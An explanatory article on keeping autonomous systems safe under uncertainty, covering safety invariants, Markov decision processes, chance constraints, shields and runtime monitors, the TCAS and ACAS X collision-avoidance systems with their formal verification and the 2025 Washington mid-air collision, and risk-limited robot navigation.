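# Keeping an Autonomous System Safe While It Runs: Probabilistic Planning, Safety Invariants and Runtime Monitoring

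## What it means to keep a safety property true when outcomes are uncertain

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions while it runs, such as an aircraft autopilot, a warehouse robot, a driverless car or a software agent with access to someone's files. It usually has a task to finish and a condition that must stay true while it works. For example, an aircraft must keep clear of other traffic, and a robot must not hit its own body with its arm. Wind, sensor noise and other people's behaviour make the results of the system's actions partly random, so a controller that would be safe in a predictable world may fail in the real one. The methods for dealing with this come from both program verification and control theory, so several of the ideas have two names.

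Suppose a drone delivers parcels across a town and must never enter a closed zone around a hospital's helipad. The operator wants fast deliveries, but the fastest routes run close to the zone's edge.

### Safety properties and invariants

"The drone is outside the zone" is a safety property, a condition that must hold at every moment of a run. The term comes from software. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) distinguished safety properties, which state that something will not happen, from liveness properties, which state that something must happen. "The parcel arrives" is a liveness property. A drone that never takes off satisfies the safety property but not the liveness property, so a safety property alone poorly describes what the operator wants.

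Lamport also gave a way to prove that a safety property holds for a whole run. In his example, one process puts messages into a buffer of fixed size and another takes them out. He wanted to show that the first never writes to a full buffer and the second never reads from an empty one. There are too many possible orders of events to list, so he checked that a suitable condition is true at the start and that any single step taken while it is true leaves it true. By induction, the condition then holds for as long as the program runs.

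For the drone, the safety property itself fails the second check. Suppose the drone is 15 metres from the zone, flying straight at it at 12 metres per second, and can only brake, at up to 4 metres per second squared. The property is true because the drone is outside the zone. But the drone needs 12² / (2 × 4) = 18 metres to stop, so even if it brakes fully, it will cross the boundary at about 5 metres per second.

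A stronger condition passes both checks: the distance to the zone is at least the stopping distance. The slack is the difference between these two distances. Under full braking for *t* seconds, both shrink by 12*t* − 2*t*² metres, so the slack does not change. A drone that starts with some slack can therefore always keep it. The condition is a safety invariant because it is true at the start, the system's choices keep it true at every step, and it implies the safety property. Computer scientists call it an inductive invariant. Lamport (2024) points out in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* that the step check must succeed from every state that satisfies the condition, including states that no actual run would reach.

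Control theorists call the combinations of distance and speed with non-negative slack a controlled invariant set, which means that from any state in the set, some available action always keeps the system inside it. The drone does not always have to brake to stay in the set. At 30 metres and 12 metres per second it has 12 metres of slack, so it can fly on at full speed for one more second before it has to brake.

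The exact wording of a property matters a good deal in practice. Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues, in *The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems* (2021), fed corrupted messages to working robots and checked whether conditions such as speed limits still held. On one unmanned ground vehicle, 22 of the 27 bugs came to light only because of these checks; the usual test, which looks for software crashes, would have missed them. In ArduPilot, an open-source drone autopilot, the speed along each axis stayed within the limit while the actual speed exceeded it. (Under a limit of 10 metres per second, a drone doing 8 north and 8 east is travelling at 11.3.)

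### Adding chance: MDPs, policies and beliefs

So far the drone has braked exactly as commanded, but wind can weaken its braking. One way to allow for this is to plan every time for the worst gust. Gao, Johansson and Xie (2019), in *Computing Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets*, use the term robust controlled invariant set for a set of states in which the controller can keep the system despite any disturbance within known bounds. If a tailwind can reduce the drone's braking by 1 metre per second squared, its stopping distance from 12 metres per second rises from 18 metres to 24. This approach treats a once-a-decade gust like an everyday one, and it can't be used if gusts have no known maximum.

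The alternative is to model how likely each outcome is. A Markov decision process, or MDP, consists of states, actions, and the known probabilities P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) of moving to each next state *s*′ after taking action *a* in state *s*. The drone's state might be its position and speed, its actions might be different accelerations, and the probabilities would describe how gusts scatter its next position. A reward for each step reflects what the operator wants, such as progress towards the customer. A policy is the system's rule for choosing actions. In the simplest case it assigns one action to each state, but *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general definition, in which the choice can be random and can depend on everything that has happened so far. Once the policy is fixed, the run has a definite failure probability, which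 is the chance that the drone enters the zone at some point during a stated period.

Working backwards from the end of the run gives the lowest achievable failure probability. Suppose the drone is flying along the zone's edge with two steps left. It can continue, with a 1% chance per step that a gust carries it into the zone, or turn away, with a 0.1% chance during the turn and no risk afterwards. In the last step, turning away is safer and succeeds with probability 0.999. One step earlier, continuing and then turning away succeeds with probability 0.99 × 0.999, or about 0.989, compared with 0.999 for turning away at once. Gao and colleagues use this recursion for any number of steps. The value of each state is the highest expected value of the next state that any available action gives, and states outside the permitted set have value zero.

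All of this assumes that the controller knows the drone's true position. Usually it has only a noisy estimate, and the model becomes a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. The controller then keeps a belief state, a probability distribution over the possible states given the observations so far, and the policy assigns actions to beliefs. The belief spreads out between measurements and narrows after a satellite fix. Suppose the best estimate puts the drone 20 metres outside the zone, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 10 metres. The chance that the drone is already inside is about 2.3%. If a fix halves the standard deviation and leaves the best estimate unchanged, the chance falls to about 0.003%, even though the drone has not moved. For this reason, *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova, 2026) treats gathering information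 as a behaviour that safety requires. Its test robot started with an uncertain estimate of its position and located itself on a map by detecting its collisions with the walls.

When a system's state is only partly observable, as in a POMDP, no algorithm can decide in every case whether some policy keeps the failure probability below a given threshold. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) starts from this known result. It also states that if any policy meets the threshold, then a controller with finite memory does too.

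### Why "never" is often out of reach

Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014) point out in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* that a disturbance large enough to push a vehicle out of its permitted region typically has some non-zero probability. Its passengers must therefore accept some risk and can only ask for a limit on it. How strict that limit is depends heavily on the period it covers.

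Suppose the drone makes one decision a second and each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking it into the zone. The probability that it stays out for *N* steps is 0.9999<sup>*N*</sup>.

| Steps | Flying time | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | under 2 minutes | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 2 hours 47 minutes | 63% |
| 100,000 | 28 hours | 99.995% |

To have at most a 1% chance of failing over 10,000 steps, a system can have a failure risk of only about one in a million at each step. Risk compounds in the same way in published guarantees. Vahs and colleagues give a lower bound of (1 − δ)^*M* on the probability that a robot stays safe through *M* measurement intervals, where δ is the risk allowed in each interval. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) gives a bound of this form for sets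 learned from sampled disturbances.

The 63% assumes that each step carries an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of failure. If a single lasting cause, such as a miscalibrated compass, is behind nearly all the failures, the chance of entering the zone at some point in the flight can be barely higher than the 1 in 10,000 chance of being there at any given moment. Without knowing how the steps depend on one another, an engineer can say only that the failure probability for the run lies between the largest per-step probability and the sum of them all. In this example the sum is 1, so the upper bound gives no information. A per-step limit is therefore a weak guarantee unless someone has worked out what it implies for the whole run.

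Safety is harder to guarantee over unlimited time, though not always impossible. *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization* (2025) points out that if the noise at every step can be arbitrarily large, the system eventually leaves its safe set with probability one. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) therefore considers the probability of leaving the safe set within a stated number of steps instead.

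A drone with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each second has about a 5.8% chance of failing during a ten-minute flight, but the risk stops growing once it has landed and turned off its motors. Gao and colleagues prove more generally that a controller can keep a system inside a set forever with positive probability only if that set contains a smaller one in which it can keep the system with certainty. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) proves a similar equivalence for systems whose disturbances follow an unknown distribution. Anyone who promises safety for all time should therefore be able to identify such a smaller set, which for the drone is being on the ground with its motors off.

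### A limit on failure, or a price for it

The drone's operator can now state the problem properly:

maximise the expected total reward, subject to Pr(the drone enters the zone during the run) ≤ δ

A chance constraint requires the probability of failure to stay below a stated limit. One mission can have several. Ono and colleagues describe a small personal aircraft flying from Provincetown to Bedford in Massachusetts. Its probability of failing to keep its schedule must stay below 1%, and its probability of entering a no-fly zone or a storm must stay below 0.0001%.

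In the two-step example, with a limit of 1.5%, pressing on twice exceeds the limit because it fails with probability 1.99%, while pressing on once and then turning away stays within it, at 1.1%. If pressing on saves time, the best permissible policy presses on exactly once. Whether an action is acceptable therefore depends on the risk the drone has already taken as well as on where it is. Heck and colleagues give a small MDP in which one action is safe only after a particular earlier choice.

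Instead of using constraints, many planners subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a failure occurs. Ono and colleagues object that a penalty cannot guarantee any bound on the failure probability. For example, suppose the route along the edge saves 40 seconds and fails with probability 0.5%, while a detour fails with probability 0.01%. If the penalty for failure is 10,000 seconds, the extra risk adds an average penalty of 49 seconds, so the planner picks the detour. If a dispatcher then marks the parcel as urgent and each second saved counts double, the time saved is worth 80 seconds, which exceeds the 49-second penalty, and the planner picks the edge route. A chance constraint of 0.1% would exclude the edge route in both cases.

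Raising the penalty helps only up to a point. *CSPO* (2026) notes that with smooth penalty functions, the penalised problem typically matches the constrained one exactly only as the weight goes to infinity, and that large weights make learning noisier and behaviour overcautious. Sometimes no fixed weight works. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) considers an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remainder as possible in another. If the weights on the two required regions differ, the best policy never visits the one with the smaller weight. If the weights are equal, the reward is the same however the agent divides its time between them. The paper's remedy is to keep adjusting the weights during the run and let the policy depend on their current values. Because the requirement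 concerns shares of time, the example shows a general limit of fixed weights but does not prove that a penalty for failure must go wrong.

Another option is a constrained MDP, which limits the expected cost and can be solved as a linear program when the model is known. Suppose the cost is the number of seconds spent inside the zone and the limit is an average of one second per flight. A drone that clips the corner for one second on every flight meets the limit, and so does one that spends 100 seconds over the helipad on one flight in a hundred and stays out of the zone on the rest. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) makes the general point that limits on averages can miss rare runs with very high costs. A constrained MDP can still bound the failure probability if the cost is 1 on the first entry and 0 afterwards, because the expected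 total cost is then the failure probability. Ono and colleagues' claim that it cannot do so at all is therefore too strong. Limiting the expected cost is inadequate when costs build up over a run and the operator cares how often the total gets too high.

Penalties remain popular because a penalised problem is an ordinary MDP, which standard methods can solve. A general chance constraint, by contrast, depends on the whole run. Lu and Yi handle this by adding the remaining permitted cost to the state, so that the violation probability follows a backward recursion like the drone's. They show that learning such a policy need not take a prohibitive amount of data if each action has only a few possible outcomes. Their result assumes a planner that can solve the resulting optimisation, and they do not claim that this is quick.

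### Four places to enforce the limit

An operator can enforce safety in the plan by choosing a route whose computed failure probability is low enough. While the system runs, a component between the planner and the motors can check each command and replace dangerous ones. For learning agents, this component is called a shield. A fallback controller takes over when the main controller is about to leave the safe region; for the drone, it could be as simple as "brake and hover". A runtime monitor checks whether the safety property still holds, and whether the assumptions behind it do, such as the maximum strength of the gusts. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires this kind of monitoring, according to Zizyte and colleagues.

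Timing is one reason not to leave safety entirely to the plan. Vahs and colleagues observe that a planner using short time steps reacts quickly but lacks foresight, while one using long steps plans further ahead but reacts too late. They therefore put safety in a fast filter that corrects commands and leave the goal to the slower layers. The planner, filter and monitor also depend on one another. A monitor prevents nothing unless some response follows its alarm, and braking to a hover won't keep a drone out of the zone if it is 15 metres away and flying towards it at 12 metres per second.

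Wherever the operator enforces the limit, a safety margin has to cover errors in the model. The margin reduces efficiency because a route that stays further from the zone is longer and a drone that brakes earlier is slower.

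## Airliner collision avoidance: a plan computed in advance and stored as a table

An airliner's collision avoidance system protects one safety property, that no other aircraft comes too close, and it acts mostly in the last minute before a possible collision. Its designers enforce this property in the plan, which they compute on the ground long before any flight. They plan for every kind of encounter they can describe and store the results in a table, so the onboard computer only has to look up the answer once a second.

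The collision avoidance system is the last of several layers of protection. Rules on cruising altitudes keep eastbound and westbound traffic apart, and air traffic controllers separate aircraft that still converge. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) gives the present rate as about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours of jet transport, nearly a hundred times lower than in 1970. At more than 75 million flight hours a year, that is roughly one collision every nine years.

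### TCAS: a system built from rules

Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, TCAS, which the US Congress made compulsory after a collision over Cerritos, California, in 1986. TCAS queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude, and uses the time each reply takes to calculate that aircraft's distance. If another aircraft might become a threat, the pilots hear a traffic advisory, prompting them to look for it. If a collision seems imminent, they hear a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "Climb" or "Descend" that they must follow at once. Resolution advisories never include turns, because airliners manoeuvre better vertically than horizontally.

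To choose an advisory, TCAS extends both aircraft's current paths in straight lines. If the time to closest approach and the projected miss distance are both small, it calculates the effect of a standard climb and a standard descent, allowing five seconds for the pilot to react, and picks the direction that gives more vertical separation. It then picks the gentlest advisory in that direction that gives the required separation. In an example from Katz and colleagues, the required separation is 400 feet, and TCAS advises descending at 1,500 feet per minute rather than 2,500 because the slower descent is enough.

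Simulations suggest that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 when only one of the two aircraft carries it, and by a factor of about 62 when both carry it and both crews follow their advisories.

The larger figure depends on both crews complying. On 1 July 2002, two aircraft with TCAS were on a collision course over Überlingen, Germany. TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but a controller told the first crew to descend. They followed the controller's instruction, and the aircraft collided. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, point out that the aircraft would have missed each other if TCAS had detected the disobeyed advisory and switched the other crew from a descent to a climb. Engineers later added a rule for this situation, and pilots' procedures now give a resolution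 advisory priority over a controller's instruction. TCAS still plans for one predicted future, and that weakness is harder to fix because people do not always behave as predicted.

TCAS also alerts too often. In more than four years of US monitoring data, 51% of its resolution advisories came from aircraft whose pilots were deliberately passing 500 feet above or below each other in clear view. Another third came from traffic circling airports, approaches to parallel runways and aircraft that controllers were keeping 1,000 feet apart. These are nuisance interventions, which aviation calls nuisance alerts. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) warns that false alarms may lead pilots to distrust the system and ignore it. Editing the rules to reduce these alerts is difficult because changing one rule can affect both the collision risk and the alert rate in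 ways that are hard to predict.

### ACAS X: an encounter as a Markov decision process

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore began to fund a successor at the start of the 2010s, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X, or ACAS X. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory developed its method. The version for airliners, ACAS Xa, uses the same vertical advisories as TCAS but chooses among them by solving an MDP. Its state has five parts:

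- the altitude difference between the two aircraft
- the airliner's own vertical speed
- the other aircraft's vertical speed
- the advisory given one second ago
- τ, the time left until the aircraft are no longer separated horizontally

Vertical advisories do not affect horizontal motion, so the designers could summarize it in a single variable, τ. The state also includes the previous advisory because changing an advisory carries its own penalty.

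The actions range from no advisory, through "do not climb", to a climb or descent at 2,500 feet per minute. The aircraft then move in a partly random way. *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (von Essen and Giannakopoulou, 2014) reconstructs an early version of the model and gives its probabilities. Each second, the other aircraft's vertical speed changes by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and standard deviation 3 feet per second. A pilot who has not yet begun to follow a new climb or descend advisory begins with probability 1/6 each second. The average delay is five seconds, the figure TCAS uses, but 40% of the time the pilot has still not reacted after five seconds, and 16% of the time after ten. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer introduced this kind of randomness in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response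 Models* because advice optimised for a perfectly predictable pilot can become less safe when a real pilot deviates.

The designers use costs to represent their priorities. A near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, has a very large cost. Issuing an advisory, strengthening it and reversing its direction each have a small cost.

### Working backwards from the conflict

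Dynamic programming fills in the table from the end, in the same way as the calculation for the drone with two steps left. At τ = 0 the cost of each state is known: large for a near collision and zero otherwise. For *t* seconds before that, the cost of giving advisory *a* in state *s* is

T<sub>*t*</sub>(*s*, *a*) = c(*s*, *a*) + E[ min<sub>*a*′</sub> T<sub>*t*−1</sub>(*s*′, *a*′) ]

Here c is the immediate cost of the advisory, *s*′ is the random next state, and E is the average over the possible next states. The formula assumes the system chooses the best advisory at every later second.

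A much smaller problem shows how the costs determine the advice. Suppose the altitude gap can be 0, 1 or 2, and a gap of 0 at the end is a collision. Without an alert, the gap stays the same with probability 0.5 and grows or shrinks by 1 with probability 0.25 each. A gap of 0 becomes 1 with probability 0.5, because drift in either direction separates the aircraft. A gap of 2 cannot grow. A climb alert adds 1 to the gap with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Each step with an alert costs 5, and a collision costs 100.

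With one step left and a gap of 0, waiting has an expected cost of 0.5 × 100 = 50, and alerting has an expected cost of 5 + 0.2 × 100 = 25. At gap 1, waiting costs 25 and alerting costs 5. At gap 2, waiting costs nothing. The lowest expected costs with one step left are therefore 25, 5 and 0 for gaps 0, 1 and 2.

With two steps left and a gap of 0, waiting is equally likely to lead to a gap of 0 or 1, so its expected cost is 0.5 × 25 + 0.5 × 5 = 15. Alerting is slightly better, with an expected cost of 5 + 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 25 = 14. The table lists the costs for every state, along with the results when the collision cost is 50.

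| Steps left | Gap | Wait / alert, collision costs 100 | Wait / alert, collision costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50 / **25** | 25 / **15** |
| 1 | 1 | 25 / **5** | 12.5 / **5** |
| 1 | 2 | **0** / 5 | **0** / 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 15 / **14** | **10** / 12 |
| 2 | 1 | 8.75 / **6** | 6.25 / **6** |
| 2 | 2 | **1.25** / 5 | **1.25** / 5 |

When a collision costs 50, waiting is the better choice at gap 0 with two steps left. Above a collision cost of about 83, alerting is better. Starting from that state, the system with the higher collision cost alerts at both steps and has a 4% chance of collision, while the system with a cost of 50 alerts once and has a 10% chance. These percentages result from the chosen costs, whereas a chance constraint would take a limit on the collision probability as an input.

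In the column for a cost of 50, the best choice with two steps left is to alert at gap 1 but to wait at gap 0, where the danger is greater. The full-size table has the same pattern. When two level aircraft are at nearly the same altitude and a collision is still some way off, the best action is often to wait, because random motion will probably carry one above the other and the system can then send the airliner the right way. An early advisory might turn out to be unnecessary or have to be reversed. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that this result surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

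In another region, the table gives no advisory because it is too late for one to help. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou found that in their version, with both aircraft level and less than 100 feet apart in altitude, this region began about 12 seconds before the conflict. They attribute this to the choice of costs and note that a pilot might find "clear of conflict" misleading then. However, the chance of reaching such a situation was at most 0.3% from any starting state they examined.

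Kochenderfer and colleagues ran the full calculation in about ten minutes on one thread of a 2012 desktop computer, and the table it produced took up about 300 megabytes.

### Using the table when the state is uncertain

The table has an entry for each exact state, but the aircraft has only noisy measurements. ACAS X therefore keeps a belief state, which is a set of possible states with weights. For each advisory, it computes the weighted average of the table's costs over these states, then issues the advisory with the lowest average. This method is called QMDP.

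Suppose that in the small example, with one step left and a collision cost of 100, the belief is 70% for gap 2 and 30% for gap 1. A system using only the best single estimate, gap 2, would wait, because waiting there has a cost of 0. QMDP gives waiting an average cost of 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 25 = 7.5 and alerting a cost of 5, so it alerts.

QMDP is an approximation that assumes all uncertainty about the state disappears after the next step, so it assigns no value to gaining information. This would be a serious fault in a robot that has to touch walls to find out where it is, but it probably matters little here because a climb does not much change what the airliner's sensors can detect.

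After the averaging, ACAS X adds costs that the MDP leaves out, for example to discourage descents close to the ground. It also uses added costs to coordinate with other aircraft. The aircraft with the lower transponder address chooses first and sends a message such as "Do Not Climb", and the other aircraft then adds a very high cost to every climb. If there are several intruders, ACAS X rates each advisory by its worst result against any of them and issues the advisory with the best rating.

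### Evidence from simulations and flight tests

Collisions are too rare for flight records to show whether ACAS X is safer than TCAS, so most of the evidence comes from simulation. To simulate dangerous encounters realistically, researchers build encounter models from radar records. The encounter models that preceded ACAS X used nine months of tracks covering much of the continental United States. Researchers fit one probability distribution to the starting positions and speeds and another to how these change from second to second, then sample from both to generate as many new encounters as they need.

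The usual measure is the risk ratio, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. In the 2012 tests by Kochenderfer and colleagues, the ratio was 0.0896 for TCAS and 0.0480 for ACAS X, a little under half lower. ACAS X also issued 40% fewer alerts than TCAS overall. It issued 56% fewer when aircraft were deliberately passing 500 feet apart vertically, and 78% fewer when they were passing 1,000 feet apart.

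On approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, however, ACAS X issued 38% more advisories than TCAS. The developers had not included such approaches in the model they used to optimise the table. An optimised table's performance depends on how well its model represents aircraft behaviour, and the team found this gap only because they tested the procedure separately.

The developers produced these figures themselves, for an early version of the system. Katz and colleagues describe later work, including a 15-month tuning cycle and evaluations by other organisations. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, by Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, describes extending the tuning beyond safety and alert rates to include whether pilots and controllers would find the advice acceptable.

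Besides sampling, Von Essen and Giannakopoulou used probabilistic model checking, which calculates the probability of an event over all the states of a discretised model. The highest probability of a near mid-air collision from any starting state was about 7 in 10,000. When they assumed the pilot always responds immediately, it fell to about 2 in 100 million. In this model, almost all the remaining risk comes from slow or missing responses by the pilot.

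Von Essen and Giannakopoulou also found that, with the original costs, a finer grid of states gave tables with a lower total cost but more near collisions, because the optimiser used the extra precision to issue fewer alerts. They therefore recommend setting target rates for collisions, alerts and reversals, then searching for costs that achieve them. When they evaluated one table found this way and the original on a finer grid, the new table had a near-collision probability about 20% lower and issued only 1% more alerts.

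Engineers use stress tests to look for failures directly. One method takes recorded encounters and pushes the vertical speeds, accelerations and miss distances beyond the recorded range. Another, adaptive stress testing, uses a learning algorithm to search for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. Neither method shows how often failures would happen in service, and finding no failures does not prove that none exist.

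Flight tests check whether the simulations resemble reality. The ACAS Xa team flew 279 scripted encounters in two campaigns and used them to correct its simulation tools and learn what pilots thought of the alerts. A nine-month evaluation in normal operations across the United States then showed that the traffic advisories and the tracking of other aircraft needed changes. Katz and colleagues say that scripted flights like these are not meant to demonstrate that a system meets its safety requirements.

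### Proving part of the table safe

Simulation cannot cover every encounter, and an optimiser produces the table's entries, so there are no written rules for an engineer to check. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked out, without using the table, when each advisory is safe. They then compared the table with their results.

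They used a hybrid-system model, which combines discrete events, such as a new advisory, with continuous motion described by differential equations. For each advisory they defined a safe region, a set of relative positions and speeds from which following the advisory cannot lead to a near mid-air collision. They proved that, as long as the pilot complies, being in the region for the current advisory is a safety invariant, like the drone's stopping-distance condition. They checked the proof with the theorem prover KeYmaera.

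The time an airliner needs to climb clear of another aircraft depends heavily on the pilot's response. Suppose both aircraft are level at the same altitude, and the advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. In the model, a pilot following the advisory must accelerate upwards at a quarter of gravity or more, about 8 feet per second squared. A pilot who responds at once with that minimum acceleration is 100 feet higher after about 5.5 seconds. The model also covers a pilot who takes up to five seconds to respond and may do anything in the meantime, including accelerating downwards at a third of gravity. In that worst case, getting 100 feet above the starting altitude takes about 30 seconds.

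Jeannin and colleagues checked the table's advice against their safe regions at 648.6 billion grid points, allowing a three-second delay for the pilot. At 97.7% of them, either the advice was inside the safe region or no other advisory would have been provably safe. At the remaining 2.3%, about 15 billion points, the advice was outside the safe region although a provably safe alternative existed.

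In one of these cases, the other aircraft is 1,200 feet above the airliner and descending at 3,000 feet per minute while the airliner climbs at the same rate. They are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 180 feet per second, so they will pass each other in 22 seconds. If neither changes course, the airliner passes about 1,000 feet above the other aircraft. The table advises "Do Not Climb". A pilot who obeys levels off about 155 feet higher while the other aircraft keeps descending, and they pass 67 feet apart. The researchers traced the error mainly to the table's inaccurate estimate of the time left, and the ACAS X team began improving that estimate.

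In other cases, the table gave no advisory when one was needed. For example, an intruder might be 150 feet away horizontally, 1,000 feet above and descending fast. If the pilot began to climb during a single second without an advisory, even an immediate descent afterwards would not prevent a near collision.

The 2.3% is a share of grid points, not a collision probability. The grid is denser in dangerous areas, and the count doesn't reflect how often each situation arises. The model also treats each advisory as permanent, although ACAS X could correct many of them a second later. The figure could also understate the risk, because the proof assumes perfect sensors and an intruder that flies in a straight line at constant speed. The comparison covered only the grid points, not the values interpolated between them, and left out the costs that ACAS X adds in flight.

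Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) removed the straight-line assumption in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*. They modelled the encounter as a game in which the other pilot can independently change course or vertical speed, perhaps out of confusion, and proved conditions under which the airliner always has a manoeuvre that avoids a collision. The proofs assume a limit on how sharply the other aircraft can manoeuvre, because no strategy is certain to escape an aircraft that is strictly more agile.

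Jeannin and colleagues suggest three ways to use a proved safe region. The optimiser could give a prohibitive penalty to advisories outside the region, ACAS X could add such a penalty in flight, or a shield could screen the advisories before the pilots hear them. The shield gives the strongest guarantee, but only while the model's assumptions hold, and it adds another component to certify.

### Tuning a rule that people already trust

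A different compromise keeps a simple rule and optimises only its safety margin. Sunberg, Kochenderfer and Pavone take this approach in *Optimized and Trusted Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*. Their rule picks the heading closest to the drone's goal that stays at least a distance *D* from the other aircraft, assuming that aircraft flies straight. A fixed *D* must be very large to allow for the other aircraft's turns, so the drone often leaves its route unnecessarily. They instead use dynamic programming to choose *D* at each moment from five values between 500 and 2,000 feet.

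The researchers compared the tuned rule with the fixed rule and with a fully optimised controller that sets the drone's bank angle directly. They adjusted all three to a risk ratio of 5% and counted how often the drone left its route in 10,000 simulated encounters. The fixed rule caused 31% more deviations than the optimised controller, and the tuned rule caused 18% more. They call this difference the "price of trust".

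They argue that regulators who accept the rule for every fixed value of *D* in the range should also accept the tuned rule, in which *D* varies. This is plausible, but a proof for a constant *D* does not necessarily cover one that changes during an encounter. The simulations were also simple, with perfect sensors, constant speeds, no vertical movement and an intruder that never reacted to the drone.

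### Deployment and the Washington collision

A published industry standard, DO-385A, specifies the logic of ACAS Xa as computer code, and an FAA order, TSO-C219, describes how manufacturers can build compliant units. As of 2026, however, TCAS is still the legal requirement. The two systems will both be in use for years, so ACAS X uses the same coordination messages as TCAS. ACAS Xr, the version for helicopters, was still in development in January 2026.

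On 29 January 2025, a regional jet on approach to Washington's Reagan National Airport collided with a US Army helicopter at about 278 feet, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. According to Wagner (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation for the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, the jet's crew received a TCAS traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the impact. They received no resolution advisory, because TCAS suppresses these below 900 feet when an aircraft is descending and below 1,100 feet when it is climbing. TCAS worked as designed, since its designers had chosen those altitudes as a trade-off to limit nuisance alerts near the ground.

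The suppression left the crew few options. The airline's rules forbade pilots to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone, according to NTSB (2026) slides on pilot training, so they had to find the helicopter by eye, at night and against the city lights. Homendy (2026) says in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that they detected it about one second before the collision. AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* says the helicopter had no integrated traffic alerting system.

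Nuisance alerts also affected the control tower, which has its own conflict warning system. In the 30 minutes before the accident, its alarm was audible during 18 of the controller's radio transmissions. Homendy cites research estimating that 81–87% of such alerts are nuisances and may desensitise controllers. The alarm is the same however serious the conflict is. About six seconds after the alarm for this conflict began, the controller responded by asking the helicopter crew whether they had the jet in sight, and they said they did.

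The investigators also simulated newer systems and found that ACAS Xa would have given the traffic advisory eight seconds earlier than TCAS. However, ACAS Xa suppresses resolution advisories below the same altitudes as TCAS. Lowering the limit to 300 feet in the simulation cut the risk of a near mid-air collision by more than 90%. Equipping the helicopter with the developmental ACAS Xr, with no change to the jet's TCAS, cut the risk by more than 50%. The NTSB made two recommendations to the FAA on the altitude limits. The 90% figure doesn't account for the nuisance alerts that a lower limit would bring back, and the FAA would need to know how many there would be before choosing a new altitude.

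## Navigation among moving people and vehicles: planning with a limit on risk

ACAS X can look up its advice in a table because its designers reduced every encounter to five variables. A delivery robot on a busy pavement may have twenty people around it, each with a position, a speed and a destination unknown to the robot, and no table could cover all the combinations. Robots and driverless vehicles therefore plan as they move. Some also explicitly limit the probability of a collision, whereas ACAS X only assigns a penalty to collisions.

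The usual method is model predictive control. Several times a second, the planner predicts where nearby people and vehicles will be over the next few seconds, called the planning horizon, and searches for the sequence of controls that minimizes an objective function over that period. It applies only the first control, takes new measurements and starts again.

### Dividing the risk among the steps

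For a horizon of *N* steps, the chance constraint is

Pr(collision at step 1, or step 2, …, or step *N*) ≤ Δ

This is a joint constraint because it covers all the steps together. The exact probability is hard to compute because a robot that is too close to a wall at one step is probably too close at the next, so the calculation has to follow whole paths. A planner can avoid this calculation by using Boole's inequality, the upper bound from the drone example. The chance of failing at at least one step is no more than the sum of the chances at each step. If the planner gives each step its own limit and these limits add up to Δ, a plan that meets every separate limit also meets the joint one.

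The risk limit for each step translates into a minimum distance from obstacles. Suppose a robot drives alongside a wall, and the error in its position is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. If the risk of collision is limited to 1% over 20 steps, an equal split allows 0.05% per step. A normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 3.29 standard deviations with that probability, so the robot must plan to stay about 1.65 metres from the wall at every step.

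Suppose a parked van leaves only 1.4 metres of room at two of the twenty steps. Under the equal split, the robot has to wait or find another route. But the planner can allow a 0.4% risk at each of those two steps and share the remaining 0.2% among the other eighteen.

| Split of the 1% | Margin at the two tight steps | Margin at the other 18 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Equal: 0.05% each | 1.65 m | 1.65 m |
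| Unequal: 0.4% for each tight step, 0.011% for each other step | 1.33 m | 1.85 m |

The robot can now pass the van, but it must keep an extra 20 centimetres of margin where it has plenty of room. This works because even a large cut to a small risk widens the margin only slightly. Reducing the risk of the eighteen easy steps by more than three quarters widens their margin by only 12%.

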